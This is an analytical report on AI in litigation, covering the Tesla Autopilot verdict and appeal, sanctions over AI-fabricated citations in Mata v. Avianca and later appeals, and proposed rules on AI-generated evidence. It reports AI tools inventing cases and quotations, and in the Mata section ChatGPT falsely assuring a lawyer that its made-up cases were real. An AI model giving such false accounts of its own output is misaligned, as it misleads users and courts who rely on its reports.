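Punitive damages needed stronger proof than the rest of the verdict. The jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety. The judge told them to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger and its financial resources. At a market value of about $1 trillion, $200 million is 0.02 percent of the company. (Hanson Bridgett gives 0.0002 percent, which is a hundred times too small.)

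### Tesla's motion and the appeal

On August 29, 2025, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the awards. On liability, it mainly renewed its attack on Moore and Cummings, noting that Moore had volunteered on the stand that he drives a Model S and considers it the best car he has ever had. That is useful for cross-examination, but an engineer can like a car and still think one of its systems is unsafe.

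Tesla also disputed the three design defects the claimants had alleged: no geofence, weak monitoring of the driver's attention, and no automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. It argued that each design met or exceeded 2019 standards, that McGee alone caused the crash, and that more warnings would not have helped because he had not read the ones he had.

Tesla pointed out that the jury had awarded Angulo $16 million more than the $54 million his lawyers requested. It wanted the $129 million in damages cut to at most $69 million, of which Tesla would pay about $23 million.

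Judge Bloom refused all of these requests on February 20, 2026, finding that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief on July 9 asking it to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds liability, they want it to remove or at least reduce the punitive damages. As of early December 2026, there is no reported ruling.

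Business groups filed their own brief on the same day. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) relies on a Florida statute that requires courts to judge a design by the technology that existed when the product was made. The groups argue that because the three missing features were not standard in 2019, no ordinary consumer would have expected them.

The consumer-expectation test, however, concerns safety, not particular features. A buyer who has never heard of geofencing can still expect a car not to drive itself through a T-junction. The groups' argument is strongest on braking and weaker on geofencing, which General Motors already had.

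Tesla argued in its motion that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts that rule on appeal and finds the evidence for the braking theory too weak, Tesla may get a new trial despite the stronger evidence on road limits and driver monitoring.

Tesla probably has a better chance on punitive damages. In 2023 a Florida trial judge found "reasonable evidence" that Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective, and let Jeremy Banner's family seek punitive damages over his 2019 crash (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect*, 2023). An appeals court reversed that order in an opinion by Kuntz (2025). Tesla says federal judges must follow the reversal because the facts are essentially the same. Judge Bloom disagreed, so the Eleventh Circuit will have to compare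 the two records.

The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. Tesla and the three states say that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If that means Tesla's own $43 million share, the cap is about $128 million and the award is $72 million too high. If it means the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the award is well within it. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of its compensation share, which would reduce the total it owes to about $85 million.

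### Which explanation fits the record?

No single explanation covers both California verdicts. Better data is a good explanation for why the Miami verdict differed from the Riverside one. The Riverside claimants had only five seconds of basic measurements and could not firmly show that Autopilot was on, so they may have lost at the first step, proving occurrence. In Miami, both sides accepted that Autopilot had been on and that the car had detected the Tahoe. But data does not explain Hsu's loss, since Tesla said that she had been using Autopilot.

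The verdicts may also have differed because the Miami victims were standing outside the car. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. California is an exception. Hsu could have recovered a third of her losses there even if she was two-thirds to blame, but the jury never divided the blame because it found no defect.

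Innocent victims did not guarantee a win either. Molander and her eight-year-old son lost even though they were only passengers. Still, the reasons that Vasseur and Apsher gave depended on the driver having received warnings. Jurors can more easily use that reasoning to reject a driver's claim than a bystander's, because the bystander received no warnings. The Miami jury could put most of the blame on McGee, as Tesla wanted, and still compensate the people he hit.

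Differences in state law explain less about the opposite verdicts than one might expect. California and Florida courts both use the consumer-expectation and risk-utility tests for design defects. California's risk-utility test is, if anything, more favorable to claimants, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California's voting rule also favored claimants, since Hsu and the Riverside claimants needed to persuade only nine jurors, while the Miami claimants had to persuade all of them.

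Differences in the legal claims explain more of the split between the verdicts. The Riverside jury decided only a manufacturing claim, the kind Judge Bloom dismissed in Miami for lack of evidence. A manufacturing claim depends on what one car did on one night, so the loss of the logs greatly weakened it. The Miami claimants could argue about choices Tesla made for every car it sold, which were documented in manuals, its records and rivals' designs.

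Hsu's case also concerned design, but some of the same facts supported Tesla in Los Angeles and the claimants in Miami. In Los Angeles, Tesla cited the manual's warning against using Autopilot on city streets in its defense. In Miami, the claimants used a similar passage to show that Tesla knew where Autopilot should not be used and let drivers use it there anyway. The Los Angeles jurors blamed Hsu's inattention, while the Miami claimants argued that a better monitoring system should have caught McGee's. Reports of Hsu's trial do not describe her design theory in enough detail to tell whether her lawyers made the same argument and lost.

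The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters after the Riverside verdict that juries still saw the human driver as "where the buck stops". The Miami jury partly shared that view, giving McGee two-thirds of the blame. Brett Schreiber, the claimants' lead lawyer, has described the result as shared responsibility, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*.

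Tesla argues that evidence about the missing data, Musk's statements and other crashes turned the jury against it. This evidence probably had some effect, and Hanson Bridgett reports that the court called the claimants' use of some Musk quotations "misleading" and "manipulative". The jury also awarded Angulo more than his lawyers asked for, which is consistent with anger at Tesla. But a jury acting mainly on anger would be unlikely to put 67 percent of the blame on a driver who was not a defendant. The disputed evidence may explain the size of the punitive award better than the finding of liability.

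Timing may also have mattered. Tesla's recall and the regulator's criticism of the company's driver monitoring came after the California verdicts, so only the Miami claimants could use them.

Three verdicts are a small sample, partly because some cases settle before trial. In November 2023 Nayak listed five pending suits over fatal Tesla crashes, including the Key Largo case and one from the family of Walter Huang, whose Model X hit a concrete barrier on a California freeway in 2018. The Huang case was set for trial in March 2024, but the parties settled that year, so no jury ruled on it.

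## How do courts establish that a legal citation was invented by AI?

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited ruling exists, because real rulings are public. Whoever signed the brief must answer for the citation, no matter what software wrote it. Courts can therefore establish within months that a ruling was invented and who is responsible, though they often only infer that AI invented it. By contrast, the Key Largo suit over a car that failed to brake took years, and nobody ever proved why it failed.

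Usually, the opponent or the judge first looks for a cited ruling and cannot find it. The court then orders the person who filed the brief to produce the ruling or explain the citation. Many judges do this through a show-cause order, which requires the filer to explain why the court should not penalize them. The answer becomes the main evidence of where the citation came from and of the filer's honesty.

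### Nine rulings in a knee-injury case

Judge Castel (2023) recorded this process in detail in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers responded with a document citing rulings that supposedly paused the filing deadline when an airline went bankrupt. Steven Schwartz wrote it, but he was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read the document for "flow" and grammar but had not read any of the rulings it cited.

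Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases, and listed seven of them. Castel searched and could not find several either. On April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. A lawyer who has read a ruling can file a copy in minutes, so failing to file the full texts suggests that the lawyer had not read them.

LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one who was away. On April 25, LoDuca filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight decisions and said he could not find the ninth.

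Castel then checked the copies. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was supposedly an Eleventh Circuit ruling. That court's clerk confirmed that it was not authentic and that no one named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. Its docket number and its place in the published reports belonged to other cases. The text began with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switched without explanation to an Anish Varghese whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another invented ruling, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

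Castel noted that a judge named on the *Varghese* panel belonged to the Fifth Circuit. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because he sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit, as the Fifth Circuit later pointed out. The other checks established that the case was invented, and none of them required any knowledge of AI.

### ChatGPT vouches for its own cases

On May 25, after Castel had threatened LoDuca with penalties, Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the cases. His firm's research service had limited access to federal rulings, and he had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

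The chat history he filed shows how the fake cases arose. He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the treaty's deadline, and got a general discussion that cited no rulings. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings, and for more cases. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up". These requests all assumed that supporting rulings existed. Nobody tested whether a neutral question would have produced real cases or a reply that there were none.

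Schwartz also filed smartphone screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases it had given him were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his first affidavit, he presented this as an assurance that had misled him. In his second, on June 6, he said he had asked only after the show-cause order of May 4, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion.

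The first affidavit gave no date for the conversation. If Schwartz asked before filing the brief, he had made a poor attempt at checking, but if he asked after May 4, the answers could not have misled him into filing anything. OpenAI's records might have established the date, but the opinion mentions no request for them. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

Castel needed evidence of bad faith because he had raised the matter of penalties himself. If Avianca had asked for them, Schwartz and LoDuca would have had 21 days to withdraw the document, and after that Castel would only have had to find the filing objectively unreasonable. He based his finding of bad faith on conscious avoidance, which means that someone is aware a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Schwartz had testified that he searched for *Varghese* and "couldn't find it",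 but he did not disclose this when he prepared the April filing.

Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Before he ruled, the lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm had listed three of the fake opinions as authorities in the first version of their brief, though they soon caught the mistake.

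### Three appeals courts in 2026

By 2026 judges were finding more false quotations from real rulings, which are harder to spot than cases that don't exist. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, dealt with one such brief in February. The judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in Heather Hersh's reply brief, and asked how she had verified the brief.

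Hersh answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and asked which versions. She named six sources, which the court checked. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could contain a wrong quotation. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw do have summaries, but the quotations were not in them. The other two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court inferred that AI had drafted much, if not all, of the brief.

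Two of the errors concerned the case's own history. The brief said nobody had served a formal motion for penalties, although the opponent had. It also quoted the opponent making a concession, and the court listed that quotation as fabricated. These mistakes could not have come from a database of rulings. A careless person might overlook a motion, but is less likely to make up a quotation from the other side's brief.

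The Sixth Circuit's first clue in *United States v. Farris* (2026) was a file name. Steven Howe's main brief in a criminal appeal had reached the court as "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. The judges found three quotations that did not appear in the real authorities Howe cited. They searched for similar wording elsewhere, in case he had mixed up his citations, and found none. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentencing increase in an earlier case, when the court had upheld the increase.

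The show-cause order required Howe to produce every cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis and to say who wrote the briefs, whether they used generative AI, how they checked the citations, and whether he had used AI in the lower court. After his answers, the judges had to infer almost nothing. Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had worked on the draft for six hours without properly verifying it. He said that he had not used AI in the lower court.

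The lawyers in the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) began with denials. Mike Sethi had signed an asylum brief that cited two nonexistent rulings, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not flag them, but Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called typographical errors by substituting *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those names sound similar, but the rulings are printed in different volumes and did not support the points he had cited them for.

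At the hearing, Rounds said three times that AI had not been used, and a few minutes later conceded that it was "possible". He also revealed that a person not yet licensed to practice law had written the brief and that no lawyer had read the cases it cited. In their written response, both lawyers accepted that AI was the "probable" source.

The judges concluded, convincingly, that the errors could not be typographical, because a real case is still recognizable despite a typing error in its citation. The same "Eduardo" citation, with the same volume and page, also appeared in another of the firm's briefs. Copying between briefs might explain the repetition, but not where the case came from.

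They also inferred that Sethi and Rounds knew this when they asked for the correction, and chose the similar-sounding cases to hide the real source. The evidence for that is weaker. The order cites no emails, drafts or statement from the person who wrote the brief, and the lawyers said they had not suspected AI because their firm prohibited it. But they gave up their right to an evidentiary hearing, and their defense of the substitute cases misdescribed what those cases held. The finding about the denials in court is stronger because, whatever Rounds suspected, a lawyer who doesn't know how someone else wrote a brief cannot honestly say that AI played no part in it.

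### How much did honesty help?

| Case | What the lawyers admitted | What the judges inferred | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, 2023 | ChatGPT invented the cases, ten weeks after Avianca's warning | Bad faith | $5,000, letters to the client and judges |
| *Fletcher*, 2026 | AI helped organize the text | AI drafted much or all of the brief | $2,500 |
| *Farris*, 2026 | AI drafted both briefs and Howe did not verify them | Little | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
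| *Lnu*, 2026 | AI was the probable source | The lawyers knew their explanation was false | $2,500 each, six-month suspension, referral to the state bar |

In the three cases where lawyers were evasive, the judges said that honesty would or might have helped. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. Elrod thought the penalty would likely have been lighter if Hersh had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit said its discipline, including the suspension, was severe because of the repeated lack of candor. It also said that a lawyer in this position should immediately tell the court and the opponent, describe the error and disclose how it came about.

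Penalties were less consistent from one court to another. Howe admitted nearly everything and lost his fee and his client, while Hersh misled the court and paid $2,500, even though another judge had found her reckless in an earlier case. Differences in harm probably explain part of this. Howe was representing a criminal defendant at public expense, and the appeal had to start again with a new lawyer and new briefs, whereas Hersh's side had already won its appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit imposed a $1,000 penalty on Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer who admitted using AI in her own suit against Frontier Airlines, and referred her for discipline. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit ruling from the same spring, and concluded that courts agree on the duty to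 verify but not on how harshly to punish a lawyer who neglects it.

The Ninth Circuit stated that AI use was irrelevant to its analysis except on the question of candor. Lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false citation, and it generally makes no difference whether software or a person made it up. Judges therefore have the most reason to investigate AI use when a lawyer has denied it. None of the three orders from 2026 mentions a request for a chat history, which would have shown directly whether AI was used.

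### Citations that nobody can explain

Sometimes the origin of a fake citation is never established. In an English case against the London Borough of Haringey, the claimant's barrister cited five nonexistent rulings. Regan (2025), writing in *The insider* after a first judgment in April 2025, observed that people suspected AI but there was no accepted account of where the rulings came from. The High Court issued *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) on June 6, after a hearing on whether to start contempt proceedings.

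According to Mosby, the barrister in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* denied using AI but could not explain the citations to the court's satisfaction. In the judges' view, the barrister had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Both could amount to contempt, so the court did not have to choose between them. It decided against contempt proceedings and referred the barrister to the profession's regulator.

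In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court did not decide where two fictitious citations in a lawyer's brief had come from. The lawyer admitted that they were fictitious and that she had not checked them enough, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) notes that a commercial tracker of AI failures still listed the case as a generative AI incident.

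A citation can also be false because a source that lawyers usually trust was wrong. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case from January 2026, a lawyer cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that had come from the research service Bloomberg Law. Charlotin records that the judge found the error inadvertent and refused to impose a penalty. It isn't clear whether a generative feature or an ordinary database error caused the mistake. In *Farris*, by contrast, Westlaw's reputation did not excuse Howe, who was at fault for not verifying a whole draft.

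### What the databases count

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court discussed AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The total therefore depends on what judges infer and on Charlotin's reading of what they imply. One lawsuit can appear more than once because the count is of decisions.

The total had risen from 2,184 in mid-October 2026 to 2,334 in November, when Robert (2026) interviewed Charlotin for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Quarterly numbers fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and says that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Elrod had written in February that the problem was getting worse.

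The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. Between mid-October and November 23 the database grew by 150 decisions, more than the 117 it held for the whole quarter, so some must have been older rulings. The counts for recent quarters will keep growing as he finds more. Better models may also be replacing invented cases with subtler misstatements that fewer judges notice.

The database contains little information about which tools caused the errors. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025, leaving out those about expert witnesses. About 90 percent of the law firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Only 34 of the cases named the tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Tools were named no more often in January 2026. Of the 50 latest decisions that Charlotin then listed, 18 involved US lawyers.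 He marked the tool as "implied" in 16 of those and "unidentified" in one, and the remaining decision was *Gharavi*.

For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched for every public decision since January 2024 that flagged a nonexistent case, whatever its source. By March 10, 2026, he had found 111 decisions involving at least 211 fictitious cases. The court found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 decisions and did not establish the source in the other 29, about a quarter of the total. A database that collects only AI cases cannot show how often judges leave the cause open.

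The figure of 82 combines findings with presumptions, so it does not show how often anyone proved that AI was the cause. In addition, 54 of the decisions did not identify the fictitious cases, so outsiders cannot check them. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also combines suspected and confirmed cases. All these counts miss fake citations that nobody noticed. Lawyers can overlook them, as the government's lawyers did in *Lnu*.

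### The toolmaker's part

OpenAI was not a party to *Mata*, nor was Thomson Reuters a party to *Farris*, so one may object that courts punish the user and never examine the product. In a 2024 test by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which both the Sixth and Ninth Circuits cite, legal research tools from Westlaw and Lexis hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the rates might have fallen since. Pfefferkorn argues that companies selling such tools must not let their marketing outweigh their disclaimers.

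The objection is strongest for people without lawyers. They filed the fictitious cases in 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions, and Macintosh Zheng argues that a person with no legal training has no reason to doubt a confident, well-formatted list of cases. He is developing a citation checker, so he has an interest in the problem, but his point is sound. He also notes that Ontario's requirement to certify every cited case as authentic does not help someone who sincerely believes the cases exist.

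Courts have good reasons, within their own proceedings, to hold the filer responsible for a false filing. A penalty protects the court and the opponent, and the person who signs is the last one able to stop the error. Checking whether a case exists is easy, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for it from the Free Law Project. The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its output, but decided that the existing rules were enough. These reasons explain why the filer is responsible, but they do not show that the toolmaker bears no responsibility.

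The disciplinary orders contain little evidence that could establish whether AI invented a citation. In *Farris*, Howe wrote his additions into the same file as CoCounsel's draft, so nobody can tell from the finished brief which words the software wrote. The court had Howe's admission that CoCounsel produced the three false quotations. A saved copy of the first draft would have been better evidence, and Thomson Reuters might have been able to trace how the tool produced the quotations. The opinion mentions no request for the draft or a trace.

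A lawyer who sued a toolmaker for negligent misrepresentation, the theory that succeeded against Air Canada, would have to show that relying on the output was reasonable. That would be hard for someone with a professional duty to read every case cited. It might be easier against a legal publisher that sold its product for this work than against OpenAI, whose general warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters. People representing themselves would have a better argument about reliance but might struggle to prove a loss, because they would have to show that a brief with real citations would have done better. The theory would probably not help opposing parties who spent hours searching for cases that did not exist, because they never relied on the software's answers.

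## When will a court accept an AI system's output as evidence?

When someone offers an AI system's output, such as a damages estimate or a match between two faces, to prove a fact, the court has to decide whether the system is reliable enough to believe. Unlike a cited ruling, the output may have no source that the judge can look up. A proposed American rule would make the party offering the output prove its reliability, whereas English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not.

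### Three answers from Copilot

Michael Weber of Saratoga County, New York, left a trust for his son Owen that came to include a vacation property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. Owen's aunt Susan Weber, the trustee, sold the property in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen objected that she should have sold it much earlier. To calculate the trust's loss, his expert, Charles Ranson, assumed that the property had been sold in 2004 and $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model.

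Ranson could not recall what he had asked Copilot, name the sources it had used, or explain how it worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf therefore tried it himself, as he recounts in *Matter of Weber* (Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, 2024). He asked what $250,000 placed in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. One court computer returned $949,070.97, another $948,209.63, and a third a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but wrote that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

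Unlike a spreadsheet, a chatbot can give different results from the same input. Its language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a number, and the software usually chooses among the likely ones partly at random. Each choice affects the later predictions, so one different digit near the start can change everything after it. A chatbot that searches the web may also find different pages each time, and the company that runs it may route two identical questions to different versions of the model. Nobody established which of these explained Copilot's three answers.

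The three answers varied by only about 0.3 percent, which would rarely matter in a damages estimate if the true figure lay in that range. The more important question is whether it did. All three answers imply growth of about 8.65 percent a year, which anyone could have compared with the fund's published returns, but the opinion reports no such comparison. If Copilot started from the same wrong growth rate each time, its answers would all be wrong even though they agreed closely. Schopf also noted that his first figure differed from Ranson's, but that proves little, because Ranson could not remember what he had asked, so the judge could not ask the same question.

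Schopf then asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It replied that experts should always verify them first, and he took this as a sign that its developers saw the need for human supervision. Microsoft's documentation would have been better evidence, because a chatbot generates statements about itself in the same way as its other answers. The lawyer in *Mata* got a false answer when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real.

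Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts should hold a hearing on such evidence under the Frye standard, which New York uses. Ranson insisted that his field generally accepted tools like Copilot but could not name a publication to support this. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court accepted the results of DNA software. Experts in that case had explained the mathematics at a full hearing and cited peer-reviewed articles.

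The Copilot answers did not decide the case. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations because they began more than three years before the trust owned the property and left out the proceeds of the actual sale. Ranson had also skipped the analysis he called the industry standard, saying it cost too much. In any event, Owen Weber had not proved that his aunt breached her duty, so no damages were due.

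In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman objected to a special rule for AI. He argued that an expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the numbers, and that a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. That duty would certainly have caught Ranson. But the other side can recalculate a spreadsheet, whereas a chatbot may not give the same answer when asked the disclosed question again, so the expert would also need to have saved the original answer and noted the version of the tool.

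### False references in experts' reports

AI can also damage an expert's evidence without supplying any of the opinions in it. Minnesota bans deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos or recordings) that are meant to harm political candidates or sway elections. Opponents sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case. On November 1, 2024, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, co-director of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, on the dangers of deepfakes. The challengers' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) pointed out in a court filing that two of the journal articles cited in the declaration did not exist.

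Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) describes Hancock's explanation. He had used the language model GPT-4o to help with a first draft and typed "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a reference later. The model replaced the placeholders with invented references, and he did not notice. This affected three passages, one of which should have cited one of his own articles.

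In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*. She did not fault him for using AI in research. But she wrote that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court", according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025).

One can argue that this was too harsh, because Hancock knew the field and agreed with the statements that the false references supported, so his opinions may well have been correct. In the Key Largo case, Judge Bloom had stressed that a judge may not exclude experts for lack of credibility. But that principle protects the jury's role, and Provinzino was deciding the injunction request without a jury, so she had to judge Hancock's credibility herself. False references are also more serious than ordinary mistakes because a judge without technical training uses references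 to check an expert.

Provinzino also wrote that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* on the tracker Legal AI Governance. *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, drew the same lesson and advised lawyers to review their experts' reports carefully before submitting them.

In a 2026 case, a federal court in western Washington excluded an expert report under Rule 702, finding that its inaccurate citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable. The plaintiff's lawyer had offered the report to oppose summary judgment. *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026), published on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog, covers the court's orders in the case. The lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare expert reports and that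 two AI tools, which she said she did not understand, had generated the inaccurate citations. The experts apparently had not checked them.

This goes further than *Kohls*, because the court tied the false citations to the reliability of the opinions and not just to the expert's credibility. The reasoning works where an opinion depends on the missing sources, since Rule 702 requires sufficient facts or data. It is weaker where the expert has independent grounds, such as measurements or an examination. A court could then strike the false references and keep the rest.

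### Rule 707 and output without an expert

Ranson and Hancock could at least answer for their use of AI. A party may also offer a system's output without an expert, either directly or through a witness who merely "pressed the button", in the words of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules for US federal courts, gives facial recognition as an example. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to such evidence. The existing rule on authenticating a computer process requires less proof, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

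To close the gap, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the vote was eight to one, with the Justice Department against. Under the June 2025 wording, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, if a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", the judge must find that it meets Rule 702's requirements before admitting it. The rule exempts "the output of basic scientific instruments", such as a thermometer reading.

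Proskauer gives the committee's example of a malpractice suit in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A human specialist who gave that opinion would have to show that their method was reliable, and Rule 707 would require the party offering the report to show the same for the software.

Public comment on the proposed rule ran until February 16, 2026. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Those rules apply when there is an expert, but the proposal concerns cases without one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine" is so vague that the rule would literally cover any computer printout. This overstates the problem, since a printout of someone's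 emails would not require expert testimony. A witness at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) thought that AI needed its own standards, and that judges should not have to adapt wording meant for human experts to algorithms.

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorsed proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already offering AI evidence without experts. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As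 Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Roth's answer is convincing, because a rule that adds a requirement can hardly make such evidence easier to admit. It is less clear how often the problem arises, and a few commenters wanted to wait until courts had more examples.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It had prepared a redraft that answered several of the objections:

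| | Wording of June 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | Product of artificial intelligence |
| Exemption | Basic scientific instruments | Facts beyond reasonable dispute, which a judge may accept without proof |
| Expert to explain the system | Not required | Ordinarily required, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required |

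The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This definition may still be too broad. It arguably covers a thermostat, which decides when to turn on the heating, and the redraft doesn't exempt simple instruments.

The draft committee note, which explains how judges should apply the rule, describes reliability more broadly than Schopf did in *Weber*. Judges would consider whether the output "can be reproduced or audited", but also which records the system keeps, whether its training data represents the people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They would also consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it.

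According to the note, judges should usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reaches its results. A party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that the error rate is low. Putting accuracy ahead of reproducibility is sensible, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time, and one whose answers vary slightly around the right one may be good enough. The people who design the tests should decide how many repeated runs are needed to measure that variation.

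None of this is law, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The symposium would also cover a separate draft on deepfakes, which raise a different problem because the party offering one presents it as a genuine recording, not as AI output. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Until a new rule takes effect, federal judges have to rely on the existing ones.

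### The English presumption and the Post Office

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering computer evidence to prove that the machine was operating properly. Computer Weekly reports that Parliament repealed the section in 1999 and courts returned to the presumption, as the Law Commission, an official law-reform body, had recommended. The practical argument for the presumption is that most computers work most of the time, so requiring proof for every till receipt would waste the court's time.

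The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, was one supporter of the change. It had begun to install Horizon, accounting software from the technology company Fujitsu that did not use AI, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the Post Office argued for the repeal in its response to the Law Commission and then did not have to prove in its prosecutions that Horizon was reliable.

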